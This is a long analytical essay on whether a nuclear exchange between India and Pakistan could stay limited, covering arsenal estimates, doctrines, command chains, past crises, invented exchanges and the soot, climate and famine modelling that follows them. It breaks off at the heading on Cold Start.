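# Whether a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would stay limited, and what outside powers could do about it

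## India's and Pakistan's nuclear forces, doctrines and crises

India and Pakistan have been rivals since 1947, when British India split into the two countries. Both have openly possessed nuclear weapons since May 1998, when they carried out test explosions within weeks of each other. They have fought or come close to fighting six times since the tests, and neither has used a nuclear weapon. If one did, the chances of stopping the war early would depend a good deal on which weapons the two hold, what they have said they would do with them, and who can give the order to use them.

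### Kashmir and the map

The quarrel centres on Kashmir, a mountainous region in the north of the subcontinent. In 1947 the Hindu maharaja of this mostly Muslim princely state joined it to India after armed tribesmen from Pakistan invaded, and the war that followed split the territory. India now holds the most populous part, including the Kashmir Valley. Pakistan holds the west and north, and China holds a high desert in the east. A 1972 agreement set the present Line of Control, the military line between the Indian and Pakistani parts, but neither government treats it as a final border. An insurgency broke out on the Indian side in 1989. India accuses Pakistan of arming and sending militants, and most outside observers agree. Pakistan admits only to moral and diplomatic support.

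South of Kashmir the two countries share an ordinary international border, which runs through the crowded plains of Punjab and then through desert to the Arabian Sea. Lahore, Pakistan's second-largest city, is about 25 km from India. Islamabad, the capital, is less than 100 km from the Line of Control, and New Delhi is less than 400 km from the nearest point in Pakistan.

A ballistic missile would take roughly seven minutes to fly the 690 km or so between the two capitals. If air resistance and the curve of the earth are ignored, a body launched over a distance R, at the angle that needs the least launch speed, stays up for √(2R/g) seconds, where g is the acceleration of gravity. For 690 km that is about 375 seconds, and a real missile needs perhaps a minute more because it must first build up speed. In the Cold War, American and Soviet leaders could expect about half an hour between the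 launch of a land-based missile from the other's territory and its arrival.

### Warheads and the means to deliver them

Neither government publishes the size of its arsenal. The most widely used estimates come from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook. They put India's arsenal at about 190 warheads in January 2026, slightly more than a year earlier, and Pakistan's at about 170, unchanged. The table breaks these totals down by weapon.

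| Country | Weapon | Range (km) | Warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Jaguar aircraft | 1,600 | 16 |
| India | Mirage 2000H aircraft | 1,850 | 32 |
| India | Prithvi-II ballistic missile | 250–350 | 24 |
| India | Agni-I ballistic missile | over 700 | 16 |
| India | Agni-II ballistic missile | over 2,000 | 16 |
| India | Agni-III ballistic missile | over 3,200 | 16 |
| India | Agni-IV ballistic missile | over 3,500 | 8 |
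| India | Agni-V ballistic missile | over 5,000 | 24 |
| India | K-15 submarine missile | 700 | 12 |
| India | Others in store | – | 26 |
| Pakistan | Mirage III/V aircraft | 2,100 | 36 |
| Pakistan | Nasr ballistic missile | 70 | 24 |
| Pakistan | Abdali ballistic missile | 200 | 10 |
| Pakistan | Ghaznavi ballistic missile | 300 | 16 |
| Pakistan | Babur cruise missile | 350–450 | 12 |
| Pakistan | Shaheen-I/IA ballistic missile | 750–900 | 16 |
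| Pakistan | Ghauri ballistic missile | 1,250 | 24 |
| Pakistan | Shaheen-II ballistic missile | 2,000 | 24 |
| Pakistan | Others in store | – | 8 |

These numbers are less certain than they look. Kristensen and Korda mostly count launchers and allow one warhead for each, with up to three for the Agni-V. Stocks of fissile material offer a partial check. An appendix to their chapter puts India's weapons plutonium at 0.73 tonnes, plus or minus 0.17. At four kilograms a warhead, a common assumption, that is enough for 140 to 225 warheads, so the estimate of 190 is plausible, but so are 160 and 220. The Federation of American Scientists, a US think tank, published the same total for India in September 2026, including more than 160 warheads for launchers already in service, according to The Week's *How big is India's nuclear arsenal?* (2026). That is hardly independent confirmation, since Kristensen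 directs the federation's nuclear project.

Comparing India's 190 warheads with Pakistan's 170 is also a little misleading, because India has two nuclear-armed rivals. The Agni-III, IV and V missiles, with 48 warheads between them, have ranges that make sense mainly against China. Excluding those and the 26 warheads stored for new missiles leaves about 116 on weapons suited to use against Pakistan. Pakistan's whole arsenal is meant for use against India. This division of India's arsenal is rough, because long-range missiles can also hit nearer targets by flying a steeper path.

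Pakistan's nuclear force leans towards short-range missiles. Fifty of its warheads are for missiles with ranges of 300 km or less, including 24 for the Nasr, a battlefield nuclear weapon (one for use against troops). India's most comparable missile, the Prithvi-II, has several times the Nasr's range.

Both countries' nuclear forces use dual-capable aircraft and several types of dual-capable missile, which can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons. An enemy who sees one coming cannot tell which it is carrying. The 1998 tests showed yields of up to 12 kilotons in both countries, somewhat below the Hiroshima bomb. Kristensen and Korda think later designs may be stronger, perhaps up to 40 kilotons in India's case, but they find no public evidence that either country has fielded a hydrogen bomb.

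Both countries want missiles that can carry several warheads. India tested a multiple-warhead version of the Agni-V in March 2024. Pakistan's equivalent, the Ababeel, has flown successfully only a few times and is probably not in service.

### What each side has said it would do

India's Prime Minister's Office (2003) published a short summary of the country's nuclear policy on 4 January 2003. Its best-known element is no first use, meaning that India will use nuclear weapons only in reply to a nuclear attack "on Indian territory or on Indian forces anywhere". The phrase "Indian forces anywhere" covers Indian soldiers who have crossed into Pakistan, so India's condition for nuclear use would be met if Pakistan fired even one small warhead at an Indian tank column on Pakistan's own soil.

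Under the same policy, India's retaliation will be "massive and designed to inflict unacceptable damage". The published summary contains no smaller option, though many analysts doubt that an Indian prime minister would retaliate massively after a small nuclear strike on troops. The word "massive" was new in 2003. *India's Draft Nuclear Doctrine*, the 1999 draft published by the Arms Control Association, referred to a punitive response and a "punishing strike".

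India's no-first-use policy has an exception for major attacks with biological or chemical weapons on India or on Indian forces anywhere. India keeps the option of a nuclear reply to such an attack, whereas it promises one after a nuclear attack.

It is unclear how far India's no-first-use pledge binds it. In August 2019 the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, said that what happens in future would depend on the circumstances. The Week's *India expands nuclear arsenal to 190 warheads, deploys some for first time* (2026) noted that no first use was still the stated policy in June 2026. Pakistani officials have long said that they cannot base their plans on a promise that India could drop overnight.

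Pakistan has made no such promise and has never published a full doctrine. Its economy is about a tenth the size of India's and its conventional forces are smaller, so it uses the threat of going nuclear first to hold off an Indian invasion. The nearest thing to an official list of conditions came from Lieutenant General Khalid Kidwai, then head of the Strategic Plans Division, the military office that runs Pakistan's arsenal. He spoke to two Italian physicists, Paolo Cotta-Ramusino and Maurizio Martellini, who published their account in January 2002, when the two armies stood massed along the border. Pakistan would use nuclear weapons, he told them, only if its existence as a state were at stake, and he gave four cases:

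- **Space:** India attacks Pakistan and conquers a large part of its territory.
- **Military:** India destroys a large part of Pakistan's land or air forces.
- **Economic:** India strangles Pakistan's economy. The examples were a naval blockade and stopping the waters of the Indus.
- **Domestic:** India pushes Pakistan into political breakdown or stirs up large-scale subversion inside the country.

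Kidwai attached no number to any of these, so an Indian general cannot work out how many kilometres or lost brigades would be too many. Pakistan presumably prefers this ambiguity. The last two cases do not require an invasion. The list is also one officer's account from more than twenty years ago, and Pakistan has since changed its weapons and the language it uses about them.

Pakistan made the change in response to an Indian idea that became known as Cold Start. After 2002 Indian officers discussed quick, shallow attacks by armoured groups, which might punish Pakistan without taking enough land to trigger a nuclear response. Pakistan test-fired the Nasr in 2011 and soon afterwards adopted what it calls full-spectrum deterrence, a range of nuclear weapons meant to deter attacks at every level, including small conventional ones. In a 2023 speech Kidwai said Pakistan's missiles covered ranges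 from zero to 2,750 km. The upper figure is the range of the Shaheen-III, which Kristensen and Korda do not yet count as in service. Pakistan has not restated the four thresholds to match. But a weapon for stopping a shallow attack only deters if India believes Pakistan might fire it before losing much of its territory, so the territorial threshold has in effect become lower or at least vaguer.

### Who can give the order

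Under India's 2003 policy, only a Political Council chaired by the prime minister can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. An Executive Council under the national security adviser advises it and carries out its decisions, and a Strategic Forces Command manages the weapons. The cabinet also approved alternate chains of command for retaliation, in case an attack killed the leadership. The 1999 draft doctrine had mentioned "designated successor(s)" to the prime minister, but India has not said who they are.

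Pakistan's arrangement looks similar. In February 2000 the government set up a National Command Authority to decide on nuclear matters. The prime minister chairs it, and ministers and service chiefs are members. Few outsiders think the prime minister has the final say. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *National Command Authority (NCA)* quotes the International Institute for Strategic Studies' judgement that the military "would probably prevail" in a nuclear decision.

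A constitutional change in November 2025 gave Pakistan's army more power. The Gazette of Pakistan's *Twenty-seventh Amendment Act, 2025* (2025) makes the army chief also Chief of the Defense Forces and abolishes the separate post of Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The prime minister appoints a new Commander of the National Strategic Command, but only on the army chief's recommendation and only from among army officers. A field marshal keeps the rank for life, and parliament can remove him only by the procedure that applies to the president. The army chief, Asim Munir, is the only current field marshal.

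The government filled the new post on 24 July 2026 by promoting Lieutenant General Aamer Raza, as Abbasi (2026) reported in *Pakistan promotes Lt Gen Aamer Raza to four-star general*. His headquarters brings the nuclear forces of the army, navy and air force under one command. In August both houses of parliament amended the law on the National Command Authority. The National Assembly of Pakistan's *National Command Authority (Amendment) Act, 2026* (2026) replaces the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs with the army chief throughout the law, so one senior officer now does work that two once shared.

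Commentators disagree about how much this changes. Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) describes Munir as gaining full command over the Strategic Plans Division. A contributor to Asia Times replied that the prime minister still chairs the National Command Authority and that central control of the weapons is unchanged. *President approves Nishan-i-Imtiaz for new strategic command chief* (2026), in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, likewise reports that the Authority has the final word on nuclear use.

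Both readings can be true. The amended article of the constitution gives the army chief more control over choosing and commanding the officers who would carry out a nuclear strike, but it does not deal with who may order one. If Munir and a prime minister disagreed during a war, the law would favour the prime minister, but it is hard to be confident that the prime minister would prevail.

### How close the weapons are to ready

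For most of their nuclear history, both countries have practised recessed deterrence, which means keeping their weapons several steps away from being ready to fire in peacetime. Crews must take warheads out of storage, move them, fit them to missiles or aircraft and send the launchers to their firing positions. This takes hours or perhaps days; neither government has disclosed how long. Recessed deterrence makes accidents and theft less likely, and it gives leaders, and anyone trying to restrain them, some time. However, the other side may see these preparations and misread them.

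According to Kristensen and Korda, Pakistan still keeps its warheads in separate storage. India's practice is less clear. It has begun to put missiles in sealed canisters, which can hold a missile with its warhead attached for long periods, and it has sent missile submarines on patrol. Kristensen and Korda conclude from this that India "may have" begun to occasionally deploy about 12 warheads on a single submarine, but they attach "considerable uncertainty" to the estimate. Some newspapers omitted much of this caution and reported in June 2026 that India had deployed 12 warheads.

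Some older evidence supports the estimate. When India announced the first patrol of the submarine *Arihant* in November 2018, an unnamed former admiral told an Indian news site that the submarine had carried nuclear-tipped missiles. India's World, a foreign-affairs magazine, mentioned the remark in its account of the SIPRI figures. India's defence ministry had not responded to SIPRI's assessment.

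CAPSS (2026), a New Delhi think tank on air power, disputes what this means more than whether it is true. Its analyst argues that a submarine needs loaded tubes to deter anyone, so loaded tubes are a normal part of running submarines and not a sign of a political decision to raise the alert. That seems fair about India's motives. But whatever the reason for sending it, a submarine at sea with warheads in its tubes has skipped most of the steps that make up recessed deterrence.

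The exception is small so far, at 12 warheads, or about 6 per cent of India's total. The K-15 missile, with a range of 700 km, can reach Karachi from the sea but not Islamabad or Lahore. Both limits may soon ease. According to the Arms Control Association's *India Commissions Third Ballistic Missile Submarine* (2026), India has reportedly commissioned a third missile submarine, and continuous patrols require three. Kristensen and Korda expect a fourth in 2027, along with the K-4, a submarine missile with a range of 3,500 km. No public evidence shows that India keeps warheads on its land-based canister missiles in peacetime, though outsiders could not easily tell if it did.

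### The crises and the state of relations in late 2026

Scholars often use the stability-instability paradox to explain why India and Pakistan still fight even though both have nuclear weapons. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder argued in 1965 that if two rivals can destroy each other, neither will dare to start an all-out war, and each may therefore feel safe starting smaller fights. On this view, nuclear weapons let Pakistan support militants in Kashmir and let India answer with limited strikes, because each trusts the other to stop short of catastrophe. The political scientist S. Paul Kapur disagreed in 2005, arguing that Pakistan can take risks in Kashmir because a small war there could escalate, and that India holds back for fear that a large counterattack might end in nuclear use. Both accounts predict much the same small wars, but they differ on how close those wars come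 to the nuclear threshold, the point of the first nuclear explosion.

Six crises have tested the two countries since 1998:

- **1999:** Pakistani troops seized heights on the Indian side of the Line of Control near Kargil, and India drove them back without crossing the line.
- **2001–02:** After gunmen attacked India's parliament, close to a million soldiers faced each other for some ten months.
- **2008:** Gunmen from Pakistan killed 166 people in Mumbai, and India did not strike back.
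- **2016:** After an attack on an army camp at Uri, Indian commandos raided across the Line of Control.
- **2019:** After a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama, Indian aircraft bombed a site at Balakot in Pakistan, and Pakistan replied with an air raid of its own.
- **2025:** After gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Kashmir, the two sides fought for four days in May with aircraft, missiles and drones.

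India's military responses have reached further into Pakistan with each crisis since 2008. In 2025 its conventional strikes hit air and missile bases that Kristensen and Korda believe have nuclear missions. They also judge that both governments took deliberate steps to keep the fighting conventional, but that rapid escalation to nuclear use is now a lasting danger. Pakistan has since set up an Army Rocket Force Command.

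Through the second half of 2026, the most visible quarrel was over water. The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 gave Pakistan the three western rivers of the Indus system, which carry about 80 per cent of its water, and had survived three wars. India suspended it on 23 April 2025, the day after the Pahalgam attack. Global Rift's *India Froze the Indus Treaty. Now the Water Itself Is the Weapon* (2026), an article on a small news site, reports that nineteen months later the sharing of river data and the treaty's procedures for settling disputes had both stopped. India was building canals and dams to keep more of the water. On 18 November 2026, diplomats from the two countries traded accusations over the dispute at the UN Security Council.

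In June, Pakistan's climate minister, Musadik Malik, threatened to "cut off those hands" that try to control the rivers, as quoted in Outlook India's *Will “Cut Off Those Hands,” Pakistan Minister Warns India* (2026). Pakistan has warned that it would treat stopping the water as an act of war. India denies planning to stop it and says the Indus Waters Treaty cannot work in its present form while Pakistan backs terrorism, a position that Hindustan Times' *Indus Waters Treaty won’t work in present form as Pakistan backs terror* (2026) reported in July. India's terms had not changed by October, according to Business Standard's *The river in between* (2026).

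The dispute bears directly on Kidwai's economic threshold, since stopping the Indus was one of his examples. India cannot yet do this. Suspending the treaty has given it more room to build on the western rivers, but large-scale storage or diversion is still years away (Vatsa 2026, *India-Pakistan Water Row*). India can already withhold the flood and flow data that the treaty obliged it to share.

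## What it would mean for a nuclear exchange to stay bounded

If a war between India and Pakistan did go nuclear, whether it had stayed limited would depend on what one counted. A single warhead on a city could kill more people than ten on desert bases. Two countries could also keep a war to themselves and still cause hunger in many others. "Bounded" is therefore best split into several questions:

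- how many weapons explode, and how powerful they are
- what kinds of target they hit (troops, bases, nuclear forces, cities)
- how wide an area the attacks cover
- how long the exchange lasts
- how many states fight
- how much harm it does, and to whom

Governments can at least try to limit everything on this list except harm, which depends partly on their choices and partly on the wind, the season and how cities burn.

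Almost any nuclear war would be small on its first day, so whether it is limited depends on where the fighting stops and why. In a limited nuclear war, the sides hold back. If two governments fire everything they have, the war is not limited, even though they used a finite number of weapons.

### The limits kept so far

India and Pakistan have some practice at limiting conventional wars. In 1999 India used its air force against the Pakistani troops at Kargil but ordered pilots not to cross the Line of Control, according to *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2026) by Rakesh Sood, a former Indian diplomat who has worked on nuclear questions for decades. He writes that Indian aircraft spent four minutes in Pakistani airspace during the 2019 raid on Balakot. The fighting of May 2025 lasted 87 hours. South Asian Voices' *Enhancing Deterrence Stability on the Subcontinent* describes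 the crises as "limited in time, space, and intensity", often with the help of outside governments.

Fear of nuclear escalation is the usual explanation for why fighting between India and Pakistan stays limited. In *Will India or Pakistan resort to the nuclear option?*, Menon thought this fear would probably keep the fighting of 2025 small, and it did. But planning on a limited conventional war is risky. An analysis from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, warns that misread intentions, poor intelligence or an unexpected attack could push a limited war by India past its limits.

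These crises are only weak evidence about a limited nuclear war. Both governments had an obvious limit to observe, not using nuclear weapons, and a strong reason to observe it. That limit would be gone once either side had used one. Sood thinks both leaderships have contained past crises rather well, but says there is no way to know whether their restraint would last if a conflict escalated further.

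A war can exceed its limits through vertical or horizontal escalation. Vertical escalation makes it more violent, through the use of more or larger weapons or attacks on targets the enemy values more. Horizontal escalation spreads it to new places or combatants. India's military responses have escalated in both ways since 2016. After a first nuclear use, a tenth warhead on the same battlefield would be vertical escalation only. A warhead on the port of Karachi would be both, as would China joining the war with its own missiles.

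### Two ladders

Sood divides a possible conflict between India and Pakistan into five levels:

1. Attacks by militant groups that are based in Pakistan and have an understanding with its authorities, as in Mumbai in 2008.
2. Attacks by militants and regular troops together, with Pakistan denying that the troops are there, as at Kargil in 1999.
3. Conventional war below the nuclear threshold.
4. Conventional war in which one side or both use battlefield nuclear weapons.
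5. Full-scale war with large-scale use of nuclear weapons.

He places all six crises since 1998 in levels 1 and 2. That works if one classifies each crisis by the attack that started it. But May 2025 looks much more like level 3 if one goes by the fighting that followed, since both countries openly used missiles, drones and aircraft against each other's bases. So how far India and Pakistan have already moved up this ladder is a matter of judgement.

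Whether a nuclear war stayed limited would depend on the step from level 4 to level 5, which the two governments see differently. Pakistan has a separate category of battlefield weapons and a doctrine for them. Sood writes that India does not distinguish between tactical and strategic nuclear weapons, because the region is so crowded and the time for decisions so short. *The India-Pakistan Conflict Escalation Framework* (Pai, Kotasthane and colleagues, 2015) also counts five levels but bases them on each country's thresholds. It finds that both the conventional and the nuclear thresholds are asymmetric, which leads the two governments to prefer different levels of conflict.

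The American strategist Herman Kahn drew a much longer ladder for the United States and the Soviet Union in his 1965 book *On Escalation*. It has 44 rungs, from an "ostensible crisis" to "spasm or insensate war", in which each side fires whatever it can. Kahn marked a handful of thresholds between groups of rungs, including the first clear use of nuclear weapons after rung 20, attacks on a superpower's homeland after rung 25 and attacks on cities after rung 37. He put a rung called "barely nuclear war" below the nuclear-use threshold, for an explosion that might be an accident or that a government might deny.

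Kahn places 24 rungs above the first clear nuclear use, while Sood places two levels above it. Geography explains much of the difference. American and Soviet forces could in theory have fired nuclear weapons at each other in Germany for some time before either hit the other's homeland. A Pakistani Nasr missile fired at an Indian tank column would land in Pakistan, and India's reply probably would too. The first nuclear use would therefore already cross Kahn's homeland threshold, so that threshold would not give the two governments a separate place to stop. That matters if, as the economist Thomas Schelling argued, limits hold best at lines that both sides can recognise without discussing them.

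A ladder is also a slightly misleading picture of escalation. A government can skip rungs, and Kahn himself treated the ladder as a metaphor. It shows only one thing, roughly the intensity of the war, while the limits on targets, area and harm can break down at different times.

### Four invented exchanges

Some invented cases show how an exchange can stay within one limit while breaking another. The yields are round numbers close to those of the 1998 tests. The burned areas follow a rule from *Rapidly expanding nuclear arsenals in Pakistan and India* (2019), a study by Toon, Bardeen and colleagues of the deaths and climate effects of a war between the two countries. They assume that the area set alight grows in proportion to yield, based on the Hiroshima bomb, which had a yield of about 15 kilotons and burned some 13 km².

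Suppose that Pakistan fires one 5-kiloton weapon at an Indian tank column in the Pakistani desert, and India makes no nuclear reply. The flash could start fires up to a little over a kilometre away, across an area of about 4 km². Most of the dead would be soldiers. This exchange would be bounded on every count. The US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, use a similar case in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), in which one warhead is exploded away from any city to "demonstrate resolve". It is doubtful whether India would hold back, since its stated policy promises massive retaliation for exactly this kind of attack.

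Now suppose that India replies with one 15-kiloton weapon. The exchange might be over in a day with only one weapon used by each side, but the harm would depend almost entirely on where India aims. The weapon might kill a few thousand people if it hit a remote base. Toon and colleagues estimate that it could kill about 700,000 and injure another 300,000 if it exploded over the most crowded urban area in Pakistan.

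In a larger exchange, Pakistan might fire six 5-kiloton weapons at troops and India four 15-kiloton weapons at air bases. The total yield would be 90 kilotons, six times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Both governments could truthfully say they had aimed only at military targets. But Nur Khan, one of the bases India struck with conventional missiles in 2025, is in Rawalpindi, next to the capital. At 15,000 people per square kilometre, a plausible density for a large Pakistani city, about 195,000 people would live in the area around a base that one 15-kiloton weapon would set alight.

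Attacks on bases may also include explosions at ground level to break up runways or bunkers. A ground burst sucks soil into the fireball, and the soil falls back as radioactive dust that is most dangerous in the first few days. Depending on the season, the wind could carry the dust across the border or into a third country. Toon and colleagues left fallout out of their calculation, but thought it could kill more people than the blasts and fires they counted if enough of the weapons in their scenario burst at ground level.

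Finally, suppose that India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton weapons over the other's most crowded cities, and no other country joins in. Toon and colleagues calculated that this would cause 45 million casualties, including 27 million deaths. The exchange would still be limited in some ways. It would use 28 per cent of the two countries' roughly 360 nuclear weapons, involve only two states, and perhaps end within a week.

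| | One battlefield weapon, no reply | One weapon each | Ten on troops and air bases | A hundred on cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number and yield | Bounded: 5 kt | Bounded: 20 kt | Bounded: 90 kt | Partly: 1,500 kt, most warheads unused |
| Targets | Bounded: troops | Depends on India's choice | Partly: military, but some in cities | Not bounded |
| Area | Bounded: one battlefield | Bounded: two places | Partly: bases far behind the front | Not bounded: both countries |
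| Duration | Bounded | Bounded: perhaps a day | Uncertain: probably days | Fighting for days, smoke perhaps for years |
| Combatants | Two | Two | Two | Two |
| Harm | Bounded: mostly soldiers | Thousands to 700,000 dead | Uncertain: depends on the bases and on fallout | Not bounded: 27 million dead, and people abroad at risk |

The combatants are the same in every case in the table, so a promise that no other country would join the war is less reassuring than it sounds. In the hundred-weapon case, most of the deaths could occur in countries that took no part in the war.

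### How burning cities could cut harvests elsewhere

Smoke could carry the harm that far. The heat of a nuclear explosion ignites flammable material within a kilometre or more, and the blast starts further fires by breaking gas pipes and damaging equipment. If enough buildings burn at once, the fires can merge into a firestorm, a single stationary fire under a tall column of hot air that draws in wind from every side.

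Part of the smoke is black carbon, or soot. Rain washes soot out of the lower air within days or weeks. Soot that gets high enough, to perhaps 10 km, can absorb sunlight, warm the air around it and rise with that air into the stratosphere, the dry layer above the weather. It can stay there for years and spread around the world. Less sunlight then reaches the ground, so temperatures fall, less water evaporates, less rain falls, and crops have a colder, shorter growing season.

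Scientists have observed sunlight lifting smoke through the stratosphere on a small scale. Forest fires in British Columbia in August 2017 sent about 0.006 teragrams of soot into the stratosphere (a teragram, Tg, is a million tonnes), and the smoke rose from 12 km to above 23 km over two months. A war would have to send up hundreds of times more soot to seriously damage farming.

How much soot the fires make is a matter of multiplication. The National Academies suggest a formula that researchers first devised for burning forests and grassland:

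soot = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of the fuel that burns × soot per unit of fuel burned

Toon and colleagues estimate the soot from one 15-kiloton weapon by assuming that a firestorm burns all the flammable material across 13 km². They allow 11,000 kg of this material per resident, counting buildings, furniture, roofs, plastics and fuels, at home and at work. In a district with 20,000 people per square kilometre, that comes to 220 kg per square metre. They assume that 2 per cent of it turns into soot, or about 0.057 Tg, and subtract a fifth for soot that rain removes on the way up, which leaves 0.046 Tg. They estimate 8.7 Tg for a hundred weapons on the most crowded districts, many of which hold far more than 20,000 people per square kilometre.

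### The main estimates

Toon and colleagues' best-known case is a bigger war, set in 2025, in which each country has 250 warheads. A terrorist attack kills much of the Indian government, and Indian tanks cross the border. On the first day of nuclear fighting, Pakistan explodes ten 5-kiloton weapons over the tanks on its own soil. On the second day, India responds with 20 weapons against a garrison, airfields and nuclear depots. On the third day, Pakistan hits 30 military sites in Indian cities. From the fourth to the seventh day, the two countries launch 190 more weapons at each other's cities. India keeps 100 warheads back in case China enters the war.

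In all, 250 weapons explode over urban areas. The study models three possible yields. With 15-kiloton weapons, about 50 million people die and the fires put 16 Tg of soot into the upper air. With 100-kiloton weapons, about 125 million die and the soot reaches 37 Tg. In the climate model, global temperature then drops by 2 to 5 °C, rain and snow decrease by 15 to 30 per cent, and recovery takes more than ten years. Plant growth on land also falls by 15 to 30 per cent.

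This scenario helps estimate the effects of such a war but offers little evidence of whether one would happen. It assumes that attacks would spread from bases to cities. Toon and colleagues write that "because of panic, anger, miscommunication, and protocols, escalation cannot be stopped now", and they chose the scenario after consulting military and policy experts. The scenario also uses nearly as many weapons as the two countries are estimated to have. Including battlefield weapons and those aimed at remote sites, 335 warheads explode, compared with an estimated total of about 360 in 2026. Pakistan uses 210 of them, some 40 more than its estimated arsenal. Only the 15-kiloton version fits the 1998 test results.

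The National Academies designed a very different regional war for future studies. It uses 150 warheads of 20 kilotons, about half of the two countries' combined arsenals, but only 20 explode in or near cities. The total yield, 3,000 kilotons, is twice that of the hypothetical exchange of a hundred weapons on cities. By Toon and colleagues' method, though, those 20 explosions would produce roughly 2 or 3 Tg of soot, compared with 8.7 Tg for the hundred-weapon exchange. The choice of targets is therefore a better guide to harm abroad than the number or yield of the weapons. The Academies did not calculate the climate effects of their war or assign the war a probability, and they left out fallout because their terms of reference excluded it.

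*Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner et al., 2018), a study from Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, reached a much more reassuring result. Reisner and his colleagues simulated the fire from a 15-kiloton explosion in detail, where earlier work had assumed its size and the height of its smoke, and multiplied the result to represent a war with a hundred such explosions. Even in the version without rubble, which burns most fiercely, the fires made only 3.7 Tg of soot. Most of it stayed below the weather systems, so they found no large global cooling.

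### What the disagreement rests on

The two teams' soot estimates, 8.7 and 3.7 Tg, understate how much their models differ. Reisner and his colleagues deliberately overstated the soot by assuming that all the carbon in the burned fuel becomes black carbon, while Toon and colleagues assume that 2 per cent of the fuel becomes soot. These assumptions imply that about 4 Tg of fuel burns in Reisner's Los Alamos simulation and around 500 Tg in Toon's. The National Academies note that applying measured soot figures to the Los Alamos results would make the effect on the global climate negligible.

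Most of this comes from the amount of fuel available to burn. The Los Alamos team simulated a detonation above a thinly populated area about 8 km from the centre of Atlanta, with roughly 11 kg of fuel per square metre. Toon and colleagues object that this is about a tenth of the fuel density in even the emptiest city district on their target list. The objection is sound for Atlanta, but their figure for that district depends on the estimate of 11,000 kg of fuel per person, which they base mainly on studies of the developed world in the 1980s.

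Surveys from the region make an estimate of 11,000 kg of burnable material per resident look high. The National Academies list a survey of homes in Kanpur, a large north Indian city, that found an average of 30 kg per square metre of floor. At that rate, each resident would need about 370 square metres of floor to account for 11,000 kg. Toon and colleagues point out that Indian offices hold about as much fuel per square metre of floor as British ones, but people in a crowded Indian city have much less floor each. If each person has 20 square metres across home, work and shops, a district of 20,000 people per square kilometre would have about 12 kg of fuel per square metre of ground. This is surely too low, because it leaves out vehicles, petrol stations, warehouses and anything outdoors. The true figure is probably between 12 and 220 kg per square metre, and nobody has measured it well.

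That range includes the point at which firestorms become possible. The usual rule, drawn from the Second World War, is that a firestorm needs at least 40 kg of fuel per square metre, half the buildings alight at the same time, light winds and a burning area of more than 1.3 km². Hiroshima had about 40 kg per square metre and Hamburg about 150. Toon and colleagues reply that where no firestorm forms, a wind-driven fire would spread further and burn about as much in total. The National Academies consider it unlikely that every explosion would start a mass fire, as is commonly assumed, partly because collapsed concrete buildings can bury material that would otherwise burn.

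The amount of soot per kilogram of fuel is also uncertain. Toon and colleagues use 2 per cent, which is more than 2.6 times the average for burning buildings and about 40 times the average for forests. Burning oil yields roughly 4 to 5 per cent, so a higher figure could be reasonable for a city with refineries or large fuel stores. Using the average for buildings would reduce the 8.7 Tg to 3.3 Tg, and halving the fuel as well would reduce it to 1.7 Tg.

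Whether the soot causes a global winter depends on how high it rises. Wildfires around the world release about 2 to 4 Tg of black carbon every year without causing one, because most of it stays low and rain removes it. Toon and colleagues assume that all the smoke starts between about 9 and 13.5 km, and that rain removes about a third of it before the rest reaches the stratosphere. The Los Alamos simulation instead calculates the smoke's height from the fire, and most of the soot never reaches the stratosphere.

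In 2020 a team at Lawrence Livermore, the other main US weapons design laboratory, simulated a similar war with different amounts of fuel. With about 10 kg per square metre, the soot stayed in the lower and middle air, rain soon removed it, and there was no global effect. With about 160 kg, enough soot reached the stratosphere to dim the sun for several years. The fuel load in a crowded Indian district could be close to either value, so the rival results may both be right about the fires they describe. Los Alamos has since simulated a city with much more fuel, and even there only a small share of the soot reached the stratosphere. Critics suspect that the Los Alamos model cannot reproduce the firestorms of the 1940s.

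The high soot estimates for a war between India and Pakistan are probably too high for the arsenals of 2026, and 8.7 Tg for a hundred weapons looks like an upper estimate. But a government could not count on the low estimates either, since a calm day and fires at a few fuel depots might produce more soot than those estimates allow for.

### From soot to hunger

Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine*, worked out what soot would do to the food supply. Several of them belong to the same group as Toon, and their cases for India and Pakistan use similar wars and soot estimates. They took six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 Tg, and fed the resulting weather into models of the main crops and of ocean fisheries, with separate estimates for livestock. The four smallest cases are these:

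| Weapons on cities | Yield of each | Soot | Direct deaths | People without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 kt | 5 Tg | 27 million | 255 million |
| 250 | 15 kt | 16 Tg | 52 million | 926 million |
| 250 | 50 kt | 27 Tg | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 250 | 100 kt | 37 Tg | 127 million | 2.1 billion |

The often-quoted figure of more than two billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan comes from the bottom row, in which 250 weapons of 100 kilotons each are used. The top row is closer to what the two countries could do now. There, calories from the main crops fall by about 7 per cent on average over the first five years, and nine times as many people go hungry as are killed by the bombs.

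A fall of 7 per cent need not starve anyone, because the world feeds much of its grain to animals and keeps some in store. The estimate of 255 million deaths assumes that international food trade stops, leaving each country to live on what it grows, and that farmers still feed half the usual grain to livestock. If exporters kept selling and governments moved more animal feed to people, far fewer would die. Xia and colleagues do not treat a halt in trade as certain, but something like it is plausible. In July 2023 India, the largest exporter of rice, banned most exports of ordinary white rice because domestic prices were rising, a much smaller shock than a nuclear war.

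## A first Pakistani use and India's choice of reply

The smallest of the four hypothetical exchanges begins with Pakistan exploding a nuclear weapon over Indian tanks inside Pakistan. Analysts discuss this opening more than any other because both armies have been preparing for it for about twenty years. It would require Indian troops to cross the border in strength and Pakistan's leaders to decide that using a small nuclear weapon would do them more good than harm. India's prime minister would then have to choose between a massive nuclear reply, a limited one, and continuing with conventional forces alone.

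### Cold Start

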